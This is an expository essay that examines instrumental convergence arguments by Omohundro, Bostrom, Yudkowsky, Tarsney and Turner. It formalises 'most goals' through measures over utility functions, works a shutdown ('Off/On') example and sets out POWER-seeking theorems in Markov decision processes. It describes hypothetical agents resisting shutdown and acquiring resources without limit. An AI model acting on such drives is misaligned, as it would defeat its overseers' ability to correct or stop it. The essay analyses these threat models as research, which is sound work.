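# Random utility functions and measures over possible goals: arguing that most goals share an instrumental strategy

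## What it means for most possible goals to share a strategy

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals would often do well to take the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation or gathering resources. It comes from work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, where it offers a possible way to predict what a system will do without knowing its final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) describes two other ways to make such a prediction: knowing which goal the designers managed to build in, or knowing which human mind the system copies. Both require information about the particular agent, while convergence relies on a claim about possible goals in general, that the same kind of plan serves most of them.

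There are infinitely many possible goals, so we can't say that "most" of them share a strategy without first deciding how to weight them.

### Goals, plans and best plans

Goals are usually written as utility functions, which give each outcome a number, higher for more desirable outcomes. A policy is a complete plan that says what the agent does in every situation. Agents seldom know for certain which outcome a policy will lead to, so they also need beliefs, which give each outcome a probability under each policy. A policy's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, and an expected-utility maximiser picks the policy with the highest expected utility. Suppose one policy is certain to lead to an outcome with utility 0.7, while another has an 80% chance of an outcome with utility 1 and otherwise leads to one with utility 0. The second policy has an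 expected utility of 0.8, so the agent picks it.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) argues that a capable agent would behave like this by appealing to a theorem of economics, which says that an agent is open to exploitation unless it acts as if it maximised expected utility. He gives the example of a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles, wasting time and energy without ending up any better off. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to find such flaws in itself and remove them. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) is sceptical of such arguments and instead assumes expected-utility maximisation. He calls the assumption substantive, but points out that it leaves the content of the goal open,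 since any ranking of outcomes is compatible with it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, defines an agent's instrumental strategy for reaching some later state as the policy it selects because it expects that policy to bring the state about. Yudkowsky points out that nearly everyone who boards an aeroplane has bought a ticket, but they bought it because they wanted to go somewhere, not because they have an urge to buy tickets. In the same way, a utility function can favour gathering resources without containing any term for resources.

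### The informal claim

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His running example, in the lecture, is a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off or destroyed, so by its own values any action that lets this happen has very low utility, and it will act to prevent it. He then says that such robots will acquire space, time, energy and matter, because more of these helps with "almost all goals". Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, assumes that most goals require physical and computational resources and argues that a system maximising expected utility will therefore develop subgoals related to resources.

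These arguments depend on the words "most" and "almost all", but Omohundro does not say what he is counting. They persuade because each example one tries, such as chess, paperclips or diamonds, seems to fit, but these are goals that come readily to a human mind, not a sample from any stated population of possible goals.

Bostrom gave the claim its standard wording in his instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that attaining certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He proposes five such values: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological pull, and he notes that people have no drive to file tax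 returns even though doing so serves many of their goals.

"A wide range" describes how varied the goals are, not what share of all possible goals they make up. Among the first million whole numbers, for example, the multiples of ten include both small and large numbers but make up only a tenth of the total. Bostrom also writes of objectives useful for "almost any" final goal, which does sound like a share, but he names no measure there either. This hardly matters for one of his purposes, which is to show that one cannot assume an agent with a harmless-sounding goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, will leave people alone. Variety is enough to show that, but not to predict the behaviour of an agent whose goal is unknown.

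### The formal shape of the claim

Yudkowsky's entry comes nearer to a definition. Divide all policies into those that follow some strategy X and those that do not. Each utility function U has a best policy, and that policy lies either in X or outside it. Now give every utility function a weight, with the weights summing to one. Such an assignment is a measure over goals, and the share of goals that favour X is the total weight of those whose best policy lies in X:

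share(X) = μ{ U : the policy π with the highest E[U | π] lies in X }

Here μ is the measure and E[U | π] is the expected utility of following π, given the beliefs about where policies lead. X is instrumentally convergent when the share is large enough.

Somebody has to specify the space of goals, the measure, the partition of policies, the beliefs, the decision rule and the threshold before the formula yields a number. Changing any one of them can change the conclusion.

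The meaning of "most goals" depends on both the space of goals and the measure over it. Tarsney's utility functions assign numbers to a finite set of final outcomes, whereas other writers attach value to the states an agent passes through or to whole histories. Even with only two outcomes, A and B, infinitely many utility functions rank A higher and infinitely many rank B higher, so counting them can't show which ranking is more common. Drawing both numbers independently and uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1 gives each ranking a share of one half. A measure that favours A can give the functions that rank A higher any larger share. Yudkowsky counts short computer programs that compute utility functions. Tarsney leaves the measure largely unspecified but requires it to treat outcomes alike.

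The partition matters because a broad X is easier to establish than a narrow one. Yudkowsky contrasts "acquire resources", which covers an enormous number of policies, with "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes", which covers few and is probably worse than some other method. In the extreme case, an X that contains every policy has a share of 100% under any measure, which makes the result worthless.

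The same goals can favour different strategies depending on what an agent believes about the world. Bostrom thinks that a superintelligence without rivals would have reason to colonise space under an extremely wide range of final goals, because a single self-reproducing probe would bring in many times the resources used to build it. An agent with no easy way to expand may find that gathering more material is not worth the effort, and one that arrives after its competitors have claimed everything may have no opportunity to gather more.

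The decision rule and the threshold still have to be specified. An agent that accepts the first plan above some standard may not choose what a maximiser would, and even maximisers need a rule for ties. Yudkowsky refers to the best *findable* policy, to allow for limits on computation. One of Tarsney's definitions requires only that, in a choice between two options, the favoured one be more likely to be chosen. Yudkowsky calls X convergent if, "in an intuitive sense", it looks as though at least 90% of the utility functions would favour it, and he says that the 90% figure is arbitrary. He does not calculate the share, so his definition makes the claim precise without proving it.

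### Helping with a goal and being best for it

Suppose you want to get to San Francisco, and Yudkowsky offers to sell you a plane ticket for $20,000. Buying it would get you there, and staying home would not. But someone else sells a ticket for $400, which is probably the smarter purchase because you could use the $19,600 you save for other things.

The expensive ticket helps with the goal, in the sense that some policy that includes buying it does better than doing nothing. For the purchase to be best, some policy that includes it would have to do better than every policy that leaves it out. A strategy can pass the first test for every goal there is and have a share of zero under the formula above. Yudkowsky applies the point to the hopeful suggestion that trading with people and respecting their property is a convergent strategy. For an agent that wants paperclips, trade may well produce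 more of them than inaction. If seizing the material produces more still, trade is the $20,000 ticket. (A strategy that merely helps does tell an observer something: a competent agent will get at least as much of what it wants as that strategy would have yielded, whatever it in fact does.)

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis. The first, Goal Realization, is that certain things would increase the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, which Bostrom infers from the first, is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad quotes several later writers who define instrumental convergence as the first claim alone and then assume or argue that the second follows. As a counterexample, he notes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he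 would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

The formula covers this case because a utility function is meant to include everything the agent cares about, including scruples. The best policy for someone like Thorstad is therefore already not to rob the bank. His example does not undermine expected-utility reasoning, but it does show that listing the uses of money cannot establish what share of utility functions favor the robbery. That share also depends on how much weight the measure puts on utility functions that count the robbery itself as a serious loss.

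Yudkowsky points out that if for every plan there is another that uses one more joule of energy and has higher expected utility, then no plan that leaves usable energy unused can be the best one. He thinks this condition holds for making paperclips and diamonds, and even for keeping a single button pressed, because the agent can use spare energy to fortify the button. The condition fails for an agent whose task is bounded and whose utility function also penalises large effects on the world. A bounded task may not be enough by itself. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips, makes them, and then keeps acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there are 32. The extra certainty is worth very little, but if checking has no downside for the agent and no other action has higher expected utility, it keeps checking.

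### A worked example: Off and On

In a small case, we can calculate exactly what share of goals favor a strategy. An agent can choose Off, which shuts it down and leads to one particular outcome, or On, which keeps it running and lets it later choose freely among n other outcomes. Tarsney treats destruction similarly. An agent that no longer exists can only "do nothing", so only a single lottery over outcomes remains available to it.

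An agent that looks ahead knows that if it chooses On, it will then take whichever of the n outcomes it likes best. On is therefore worth the highest of n utilities, while Off is worth the utility of its single outcome. The agent prefers Off only if Off's outcome ranks above all n of the others.

Now draw the utility function at random, under two conditions. The first is that the utilities are exchangeable, which means that any assignment of numbers to the n + 1 outcomes is exactly as likely as any reshuffling of the same numbers. The second is that ties have probability zero. Exactly one outcome then comes top, and by exchangeability each of the n + 1 has the same chance of being the one. Off's outcome comes top with probability 1/(n + 1), so

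P(On is best) = n/(n + 1)

With n = 2 there are three outcomes and six equally likely ways to rank them. Off's outcome ranks first in two of them, so On is best with probability 2/3. With n = 9 the probability is 90%, which just meets Yudkowsky's threshold. With n = 1 it is 1/2, so staying in operation has no advantage.

The derivation does not require the utilities to be independent or evenly spread. If the utilities 0, 0.1 and 1 were assigned at random, one to each of the three outcomes, On would still be best two times in three. The result depends on the number of outcomes under On and Off, not on survival itself, so describing Off as several distinct outcomes would change it.

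The argument requires that the agent can choose freely among the n outcomes after On. If chance picked the outcome, On would be worth the average of the n utilities. With utilities drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability that On is better would then fall to one half, however large n was. The condition on ties also matters, though less. If n = 2 and a fair coin decides whether each outcome is worth 0 or 1, On is strictly better with probability 3/8, Off is strictly better with probability 1/8, and they tie with probability 1/2. An agent that follows Tarsney's rule and settles ties by tossing a coin chooses On with probability 5/8, slightly less than the 2/3 expected without ties.

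A different idealisation strengthens the case for On. Tarsney supposes that a surviving agent could obtain the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing. Off's outcome is then also available after On, so On is no worse than Off for any utility function, and it is strictly better with probability n/(n + 1).

The argument depends mostly on exchangeability, a claim about the measure that the structure of the choice does not support. Suppose the goals hardly distinguish among the n outcomes that follow On, so all n receive nearly the same utility, drawn independently of Off's but from the same distribution. On then wins only about half the time, even with n = 9. Tarsney defends treating outcomes alike as the right way to represent ignorance of an agent's final goals. Yudkowsky's measure over short programs lacks this symmetry because some outcomes take fewer bits to single out than others.

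## Weighting goals by the length of the program that states them

Yudkowsky weights each goal by the length of the shortest computer program that can state it, so a goal with a short description counts for more than one that needs a long list of special cases. His measure therefore lacks the symmetry of the Off and On example.

An example from his Arbital entry on instrumental convergence shows why short descriptions might matter. Explorers land on a distant planet and find giant metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables that carry high-voltage current. They can't tell whether the builders wanted cars, computers or something else, but they can guess that somebody built the structure on purpose, because many goals require moving material and energy efficiently. The builders might instead have wanted those exact pipes in those exact places. That goal also fits the evidence, but stating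 it takes a long list of positions, so a measure that favours short descriptions gives it very little weight.

### The random utility function

In Arbital's *Random utility function*, Yudkowsky defines the term as a utility function drawn from "some simple probability measure" over formal, compact specifications of utility functions. In his example, a specification is a computer program that reads a description of an outcome and returns a number. The Kolmogorov complexity of a utility function U, written K(U), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The function's weight is

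weight(U) = 2^(-K(U))

so each extra bit halves the weight. The weights add up to a finite total as long as no complete program is also the beginning of a longer one, a condition that also appears in MathWorld's *Algorithmic Probability*. Dividing every weight by that total makes them sum to one.

Yudkowsky calls this measure obvious and suggests ways to amend it. Some programs never finish running, so they never return a utility. The formula also puts a lot of weight on extremely short programs, some of which may just return the same number for every outcome. Other programs encode goals that no agent could work towards. He does not settle on particular amendments, so he ends up with a family of measures.

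He also rules out two other things that "a random utility function" might mean. One is the utility function of an agent picked at random from those that exist. He gives no reason for excluding it, but it would change the question to what existing agents happen to want. Natural selection has given many living things drives of their own. Yudkowsky's example, in the Arbital entry on convergence, is human curiosity, which people feel even when the information is of no further use to them. If most existing agents turned out to try to stay alive, this might only show what evolution favours, not what serves most goals.

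The other is a function that gives every distinguishable outcome its own independent random value between 0 and 1. Yudkowsky objects in the Arbital entry on random utility functions that nobody could optimise for such a function, even for pay. Two futures that differ only in the position of a grain of dust would have unrelated values, and no agent controls the future in that much detail. Any realistic plan spreads its probability over a huge number of distinguishable futures, whose random values average close to one half, so all plans look about equally good. Such a function is also not compact. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, and a table with one random bit for each setting would almost always take more than 1,000 bits to write down.

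Compact goals can also be impossible to pursue. Yudkowsky gives an example in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, where he argues that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. An agent might want the hash of the universe's complete quantum state, a scrambled code of fixed length computed from that state, to equal 0 as often as possible. This goal takes one sentence to state, but nobody could find a plan that achieves it. Yudkowsky's thesis is that an agent can be as good at pursuing a goal as people would be if aliens paid them enough. The thesis doesn't cover goals that people couldn't work out how to achieve at any price, so he treats tractability as a separate condition from brevity.

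### Why equal weights need a cut-off

No probability distribution can give every program the same weight, because there are infinitely many programs. The probabilities have to add up to one, but they would add up to infinity if every program had the same positive probability, and to zero if every program had probability zero.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Infinity*, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti observed that a fair lottery over the natural numbers conflicts with countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. He gave up the rule. Anyone who wants to keep it has to make the weights fall off with length, as 2^(-K(U)) does, or consider only a finite set of programs.

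Yudkowsky gives longer programs less weight in his entry on random utility functions, but counts every program in a finite set equally in his entry on convergence. The two measures can give different answers because the first favours the shortest programs, while the second favours the longest, since there are more of them.

### The semiformal definition

Yudkowsky gives the finite version in the Arbital entry on convergence, in a passage he calls a semiformalisation. He begins with utility functions that take a description of an outcome, written in some language, and return a rational number. This number must be computable in a realistic amount of time. The links between policies, outcomes and utilities must also be regular enough that a realistic amount of computing power can find policies with high expected utility.

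He then chooses a simple programming language, such as the language of Turing machines or Python 2 without most of its system libraries, and a simple way to encode its programs as bit strings. He takes all programs between 20 and 1000 bits long. At eight bits per character, the upper limit allows 125 characters of Python, about one longish sentence, but there are about 2 × 10^301 bit strings in this range.

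Yudkowsky filters these programs for "boundedness and tractability", but does not say whether boundedness refers to the size of the utilities or to a program's running time. Either would make sense. If utilities can grow without limit, a plan may have no definite expected utility, and an agent that has to make a decision cannot use a program that runs for too long.

The filter affects what a share of 90% would mean. It removes goals that agents have no way of working towards, such as the hash goal, and keeps those that an agent's actions can predictably advance. Extra energy or computing power also seems most likely to help with the goals it keeps, so part of the convergence may come from the filter. If only one program in a thousand passed, a strategy could be best for 90% of those that passed but for fewer than one in a thousand of the original programs. The restriction is still reasonable,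 because an agent can't plan for a goal it has no way of pursuing, but it limits the claim to most tractable goals.

The last step applies the 90% threshold to the remaining functions. Each earlier step outlines a procedure that someone could make exact, but this one relies only on whether the share looks large enough "in an intuitive sense".

### Arguing for convergence without computing a share

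Yudkowsky has good reason not to attempt the calculation. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007) explain in *Algorithmic probability* that the universal prior, the standard measure that favours short programs, is not computable and can only be approximated. The finite set avoids part of this difficulty but contains far too many programs to check one by one. Drawing a few hundred at random would make the number manageable, but someone would still have to judge which policy is best in the real universe for each program that passed the filter.

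The Arbital entry on convergence tests resource acquisition against four chosen goals: making as many paperclips as possible, making diamonds, keeping a single button pressed for as long as possible, and creating a flourishing intergalactic civilisation full of happy, sapient beings. These outcomes have little in common, and the best policies for reaching them would differ in their details. But paperclips and diamonds both take matter and energy to make, keeping the button pressed requires fortresses and repairs, and with more resources the civilisation could be larger and its members could live longer.

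These goals differ greatly, but Yudkowsky chose them and did not draw them from his set of programs. The flourishing civilisation may not even belong to the set. In Arbital's *Complexity of value*, he argues that the things people value for their own sake can't be written in one page of Python. If so, a program that stated this goal properly would exceed the 125-character cut-off. Weighting by 2^(-K(U)) would still give the goal some weight, but only a minuscule amount.

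Yudkowsky's general argument relies on the one-more-joule condition. An agent has reason to use all the energy it can get if, for every plan π_i that leaves some of that energy unused, there is a better plan π_j that uses one more joule. The improvement can be tiny. He imagines the button's guardian using the mass-energy of another star to raise the probability that the button stays pressed from 0.999... to 0.9999... An expected-utility maximiser never decides that the odds are good enough, so it prefers the plan that uses the star.

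Energy being useful is not enough to satisfy the condition. Since π_j is a complete plan, its expected utility already includes the time, effort and risk of getting the extra joule. If taking that joule would start a war with a powerful rival, π_j might be worse than π_i even for an agent that wants only paperclips. This is less of a problem in Yudkowsky's illustrations, where the agent faces no serious opposition.

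A goal can fail the condition and still favour gathering resources, because an agent may want much more energy than it has without wanting all of it. Yudkowsky supports this weaker claim with a comparison to games. We can't predict each move of a chess program that plays far better than we do, but we can predict that it will win. He asks us to treat the real world as an enormously complicated game that opens with a choice between "Gather more resources later" and "Never gather any more resources later". He thinks we can guess which option a highly capable player would prefer, even without knowing its later moves.

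That seems right for most goals that come to mind. But an agent that gathers one more joule and then stops also counts as choosing to gather more resources later. If 90% of goals favoured this option, we would know that few agents refuse all further resources, but not how much the others would take. The one-more-joule condition supports a claim about how much agents would take, but only for goals that meet it, and Yudkowsky does not estimate how many do.

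Yudkowsky also says that critics can defeat a claim of convergence by finding a better plan outside X. Suppose an agent could make 10^55 paperclips by using most of the mass-energy of the stars it can reach. To show that it would not gather resources, a critic would have to describe a plan that makes more than 10^55 without gathering any. Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that any such plan could make 10^60. If someone did find a plan outside X that beat every obvious plan inside X for most goals, he says, we should consider convergence on X very improbable until someone found a still better plan inside X.

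Resource acquisition does well on this demanding test when the goal is making paperclips, but the argument is less secure for goals that nobody has examined. Our failure to think of a better plan is also weaker evidence when the agent is much more capable than we are, since it might find one we missed. Yudkowsky considers this risk much smaller for a strategy as broad as "acquire resources" than for a narrow one.

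### Bounded goals that avoid large effects

Yudkowsky does not expect any strategy to be best for every possible goal. In the Arbital entry on orthogonality, he considers minds that each take a million bits to describe. Any one of these 2^1,000,000 minds could falsify a claim that none of them has some property, so he prefers claims about most minds, which can be true despite exceptions.

His main exception to resource acquisition in the Arbital entry on convergence is an agent with a bounded task and a penalty for large effects, which he expects to acquire only the minimum resources its task requires. *Asymptotically unambitious artificial general intelligence* presents an algorithm that is meant, in the long run, not to seek arbitrary power, and describes it as an exception to the convergence thesis. A single, deliberately designed exception is consistent with the claim that most goals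 share an instrumental strategy.

Yudkowsky replies that such agents are rare. He argues that most functions in a computationally simple language for utility functions "wouldn't happen to have both of these properties". The measure supports this well, because a penalty for large effects needs code that defines an effect, measures its size and compares the result with what would have happened otherwise. Each bit of that code halves the function's weight, so a random string of bits is unlikely to contain it.

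This makes it plausible that few goals give an agent a reason to keep its resource use low. Yudkowsky words his conclusion similarly, saying that under a majority of functions an agent would not by default try to use fewer resources. But the other goals may not give it a reason to use more. Suppose a utility function returns 1 if a certain lamp is lit at noon tomorrow and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for large effects. Before noon, the agent has a reason to collect spare batteries and guard the lamp. It has no reason to set out for distant stars, because it can't reach them in time to help, and after noon every plan is as good as any other. This goal belongs to the large majority that lack at least one of the two features, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to use all the energy available.

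A program that returns the same number for every outcome is an even simpler case. It runs quickly, its utilities are bounded, and it is trivial to optimise because every policy is equally good. Unless the filter removes such programs for some other reason, they count towards the total without favouring X. Yudkowsky gives no rule for handling ties.

To reach 90%, he therefore needs indifferent and short-lived goals to be rare, as well as goals that penalise large effects. They may be rare, since a program that refers to noon tomorrow has to specify a date, which a program that counts paperclips at all times doesn't need. But counting over all times also takes code, and which program is shorter depends on the programming language.

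Yudkowsky adds that low-impact agents take engineering effort to build and that failed attempts would revert to the default. This is a claim about how people develop AI systems, and counting programs can't establish it. Elsewhere in the entry, he denies that convergence is a forecast.

### The claim that most optima are worthless

Yudkowsky uses the same measure for a separate claim about what agents would achieve, rather than how they would achieve it. In the Arbital entry on random utility functions, he says that the best attainable outcome for such a function has "near-null goodness with very high probability". A superintelligence with a random utility function would almost certainly fill the world with something that matters no more than paperclips.

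His reasons come from the Arbital entry on complexity of value. He argues that human values contain a large number of independent facts and that no simple principle generates them all. He also thinks that small omissions can destroy nearly everything of value. Suppose an exact specification of worthwhile happiness took 1000 bytes. An agent with 950 of them might achieve 0% of the possible value rather than 95%, for instance if the missing part was the requirement that somebody be conscious to experience the happiness. The full specification would be 8000 bits long, far beyond the 1000-bit cut-off. Yudkowsky concedes that he has no central demonstration that every attempt to reduce human values to a simple principle must fail.

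A short program might also arrive at human values indirectly. He considers a simple Turing machine, with perhaps 100 states, that re-runs entire evolutionary histories until one produces a species relatively similar to humanity, and then identifies what that species values. He dismisses this as a practical method because it would need unrealistic computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion sapient races. But K(U) does not depend on how long a program runs. If such a machine exists, human values have a fairly low Kolmogorov complexity, and the unamended measure gives them much more weight than their apparent complexity suggests. The claim that optima are almost always worthless would then depend on the tractability filter to exclude such programs.

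Neither claim implies the other. If a short program could capture everything that matters, a random utility function would be more likely to lead to a good outcome, but an agent pursuing it would have just as much reason to gather energy. The lamp goal has a worthless optimum, but the agent can reach it without leaving the room.

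## Counting the permutations of a reward function

Nobody can realistically compute a share of goals under Yudkowsky's measure. A different approach starts from a single goal, which gives every state of the world a value, and produces other goals by giving the same values to different states. In a finite world, we can count how many of these goals favour a given action. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves that in certain environments, whichever goal we start from, at least as many of the resulting goals favour the action that keeps more options open as favour the alternative.

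### An environment with eight states

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from numerical rewards. A Markov decision process has a set of states and a set of actions, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action the agent takes. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent receives at every step it spends there. Turner and colleagues study which actions are best for many different reward functions.

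The main example has eight states, which make up a starting point, two small rooms and a dead end. We can name the states and list where the agent can go from each.

| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| Start | L-door, R-door, End |
| L-door | L-up, L-down |
| L-up | L-down |
| L-down | L-down, L-up |
| R-door | R-up, R-down |
| R-up | R-up, R-down |
| R-down | R-down, R-up |
| End | End |

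In the right room the agent can stay in R-up or R-down indefinitely, but in the left room it can stay only in L-down, because L-up always leads back there. End is a terminal state that can represent shutdown, because the agent remains there whatever it does.

Future rewards count for less than immediate ones. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its size. The value of a policy is the sum of its discounted rewards.

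We can calculate this value by counting how often the policy visits each state, discounting later visits in the same way. The resulting list of counts is the policy's state visit distribution. An agent that stays in L-down forever makes 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ) discounted visits to it, or 10 when γ = 0.9. If it alternates between L-down and L-up instead, it makes about 5.3 discounted visits to L-down and 4.7 to L-up. The policy's value is the sum of each state's count multiplied by its reward.

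The available visit distributions therefore describe the agent's options. There is one from End, two from L-down (stay or alternate) and three from R-down (stay, alternate, or move to R-up and stay there). Alternating between R-up and R-down can't be better than staying in whichever has the higher reward, so Turner and colleagues call such options dominated and ignore them.

### Rewards drawn independently

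Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent with γ close to 0 cares almost entirely about the next state. From Start, that state is L-door, R-door or End, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward. The extra option in the right room makes no difference to this agent.

As γ approaches 1, the agent cares about its average reward over the long run. Going right gives it the better of two rewards, because it can stay in either R-up or R-down. Going left gives it the reward of L-down or, if L-up has a higher reward, the average of the two. Going to End gives it a single reward. If rewards are drawn uniformly, going right is best 47% of the time, going left 29%, and going to End 24%.

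These figures rely on the same kind of symmetry as the Off and On example. Turner and colleagues later drop this assumption, but independent rewards also make it easy to see how they measure power.

### Measuring power

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The best value attainable from a state s, written V*_R(s, γ), measures how well an agent starting there could do under the reward function R. Averaging this value over reward functions measures how well the agent could do across many goals.

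They make two adjustments to this average. They subtract the reward for the state the agent is already in, because it has no control over that, and they multiply by (1 − γ)/γ so that the result does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1. They call the result POWER, in capitals to separate it from the everyday idea:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

An agent in End collects the same reward at every step, so with uniform rewards the POWER of End is the average of one draw, 1/2. An agent in R-down can move to the better of two states and stay there, so the POWER of R-down is the expected maximum of two draws, 2/3.

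L-down takes slightly more work. Let a be the reward of L-down and b the reward of L-up. After adjustment, staying is worth a and alternating is worth (b + γa)/(1 + γ). The better of these equals (max(a, b) + γa)/(1 + γ), which gives

POWER(L-down, γ) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

L-down's POWER is close to 2/3 when γ is near 0, because an impatient agent's return depends almost entirely on the next state, which it can choose. It falls towards 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because the agent can spend at most half its time in L-up. So for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, L-down has more POWER than End and less than R-down.

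Turner and colleagues define power-seeking as a comparison between actions. One action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average. They also prove that if two states lead to each other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. This bound is small for a patient agent, whose γ is close to 1, so large differences in POWER come from moves that the agent can't quickly reverse.

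The paper presents its measure as better than an older one called empowerment, which measures how much information an agent's actions carry about what it will observe n steps later. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can reach in n steps. Using it requires choosing n, and in one of the paper's examples the result depends on whether n is odd or even. In another, two states always have the same empowerment, although one gives the agent more control over its path.

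POWER assumes that the agent finds the best policy, so it can overstate how much control the agent has in practice. There is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues give the example of a state from which three final states are reachable, two of them by only one action each out of 10^(10^10). A learner trying actions at random would almost never find those two. It would have more practical control in a neighbouring state that has less POWER, where there are only two final states and half the actions lead to each. For such cases, Turner and colleagues define a second version of POWER, based on the policies an agent actually knows how to find.

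A more serious problem for claims about "most goals" is that POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. Suppose we are certain that End has a reward of 1 and every other state has a reward of 0. End then has a POWER of 1, the highest possible, while L-down and R-down have a POWER of 0 because the agent can't reach End from inside either room. To say that R-down usually has more POWER than End, we need a way to compare distributions as well as reward functions.

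### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its permutations. A permutation rearranges the rewards among the states, and the set of all reward functions that can be produced this way is the orbit of the original. With eight states, a reward function that gives 1 to one state and 0 to the rest has 8 functions in its orbit, one for each state that could receive the 1. A function that gives each state a different reward has 40,320 functions in its orbit.

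Distributions over reward functions also have orbits. Permuting a distribution means applying the same reshuffle to every reward function it might produce. The distribution that always places the reward at End has eight members in its orbit, one for each state. The orbit of the independent uniform distribution has only one member, because every state's reward is drawn in the same way and so no reshuffle changes the distribution.

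The authors then define what it means for an inequality to hold for most distributions. Let f₁ and f₂ be two quantities, such as the probability that going right is optimal and the probability that going left is. They say that f₁ is at least f₂ for most distributions if, for every distribution D,

#{D′ in the orbit of D : f₁(D′) > f₂(D′)} ≥ #{D′ in the orbit of D : f₁(D′) < f₂(D′)}

where # counts the members of a set. They compare this to a vote among the members of an orbit, in which those with equal quantities abstain. The condition has to hold in every orbit, so nobody has to choose a distribution first.

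In the eight-state example with γ = 0.9, eight reward functions give 1 to a single state. Three of them make left better than right, and three make right better than left. The other two favor neither left nor right, because a reward at End makes End the best choice and a reward at Start makes no difference to where the agent should go.

There are 28 ways to put a reward of 1 on two states and 0 on the rest. Going right is best for 10 of these reward functions, going left for 8, and End for 7, while left and right are equally good for the other 3. The function that rewards L-up and R-up is one of those that give right its lead, because an agent can collect the reward at R-up on every step but the reward at L-up only on every other step.

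This sense of "most" is weaker than the usual one. Right ranks above left under more reward functions than left ranks above right, but it is among the best actions for only 13 of the 28, fewer than half. The definition compares right only with left, so it ignores how often both lose to End, and it also allows the two counts to be equal. It guarantees that, for at least half of every orbit, right is at least as likely as left to be optimal. In this example, that covers 20 of the 28 reward functions, including those where right and left tie.

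### Why the larger set of options cannot lose

The proof uses a single permutation, which swaps the reward of L-door with that of R-door, L-up with R-up, and L-down with R-down, and leaves the rewards of Start and End unchanged. Everything an agent can do in the left room has a counterpart in the right room, so Turner and colleagues say that the options on the right contain a copy of those on the left. The reverse is not true, because staying in R-up has no counterpart on the left.

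The swap turns any reward function that makes going left strictly better than going right into one that makes going right strictly better. Suppose that the best path on the left is worth 10 and the best path on the right is worth 7. After the swap, the mirror image of the best left path runs through the right room and collects the same rewards in the same order, so going right is worth at least 10. Going left is worth at most 7, because each path on the left now collects what its mirror image on the right collected before.

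The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, because repeating it restores the original. So each orbit contains at least as many reward functions that favour right as reward functions that favour left.

The argument still holds when End is included, because the swap leaves End's reward unchanged. If the best path on the left was worth at least as much as End before the swap, its mirror image on the right is worth at least as much as End afterwards. The argument also applies to distributions. If left is more likely than right to be optimal under some distribution, the swap produces another distribution in the orbit under which right is more likely to be optimal.

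Proposition 6.9 of the paper generalises this to any two actions, a and a′, that are available in the same state s. The visit distributions that the agent can produce after taking a must contain a copy of those it can produce after taking a′. The copy has to come from swapping pairs of states, as in the example, and it has to be exact. Two conclusions then hold for every discount rate, each with a further condition:

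- If the agent can't return to s after taking a′, then a seeks at least as much POWER as a′ for most distributions with bounded rewards.
- If the only way to reach the states that follow either action is to take a, a′ or an equivalent action in s, then a is at least as likely as a′ to be optimal for most distributions of any kind.

If a also offers an option that has no counterpart in the copy and that is uniquely best for some reward function, then for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, at least one orbit has more members that favor a than members that favor the alternative. The orbit of the independent uniform distribution is one example, because its only member makes right more likely than left to be optimal.

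Turner and colleagues apply the proposition to a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase immediately would reduce the robot's options, so they say the proposition suggests that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking it. On the podcast AXRP, Turner gives the example of someone who needs to get to the grocery store and can either ask a friend for a lift or tell the friend to get out of their life. Both choices leave the same options open, except that an insulted friend won't drive them anywhere, so asking leaves strictly more options.

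Real cases rarely match this closely. Turner calls the requirement "pretty delicate" because one part of the environment must fit exactly inside another, including the timing of each step. If the insulted friend offered even one route that the friendly one did not, the copy might fail.

### Long-run rewards and shutdown

The requirements are easier to meet for an agent that cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, because it can ignore everything that happens before it settles into its long-run behavior. Turner and colleagues describe that behavior with a recurrent state distribution, which gives the share of time the agent spends in each state.

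There are six of these from Start. The agent can spend all its time in L-down, R-up, R-down or End, or divide its time equally between the two inner states of either room. Dividing its time in the right room is dominated, which leaves five that can be uniquely best.

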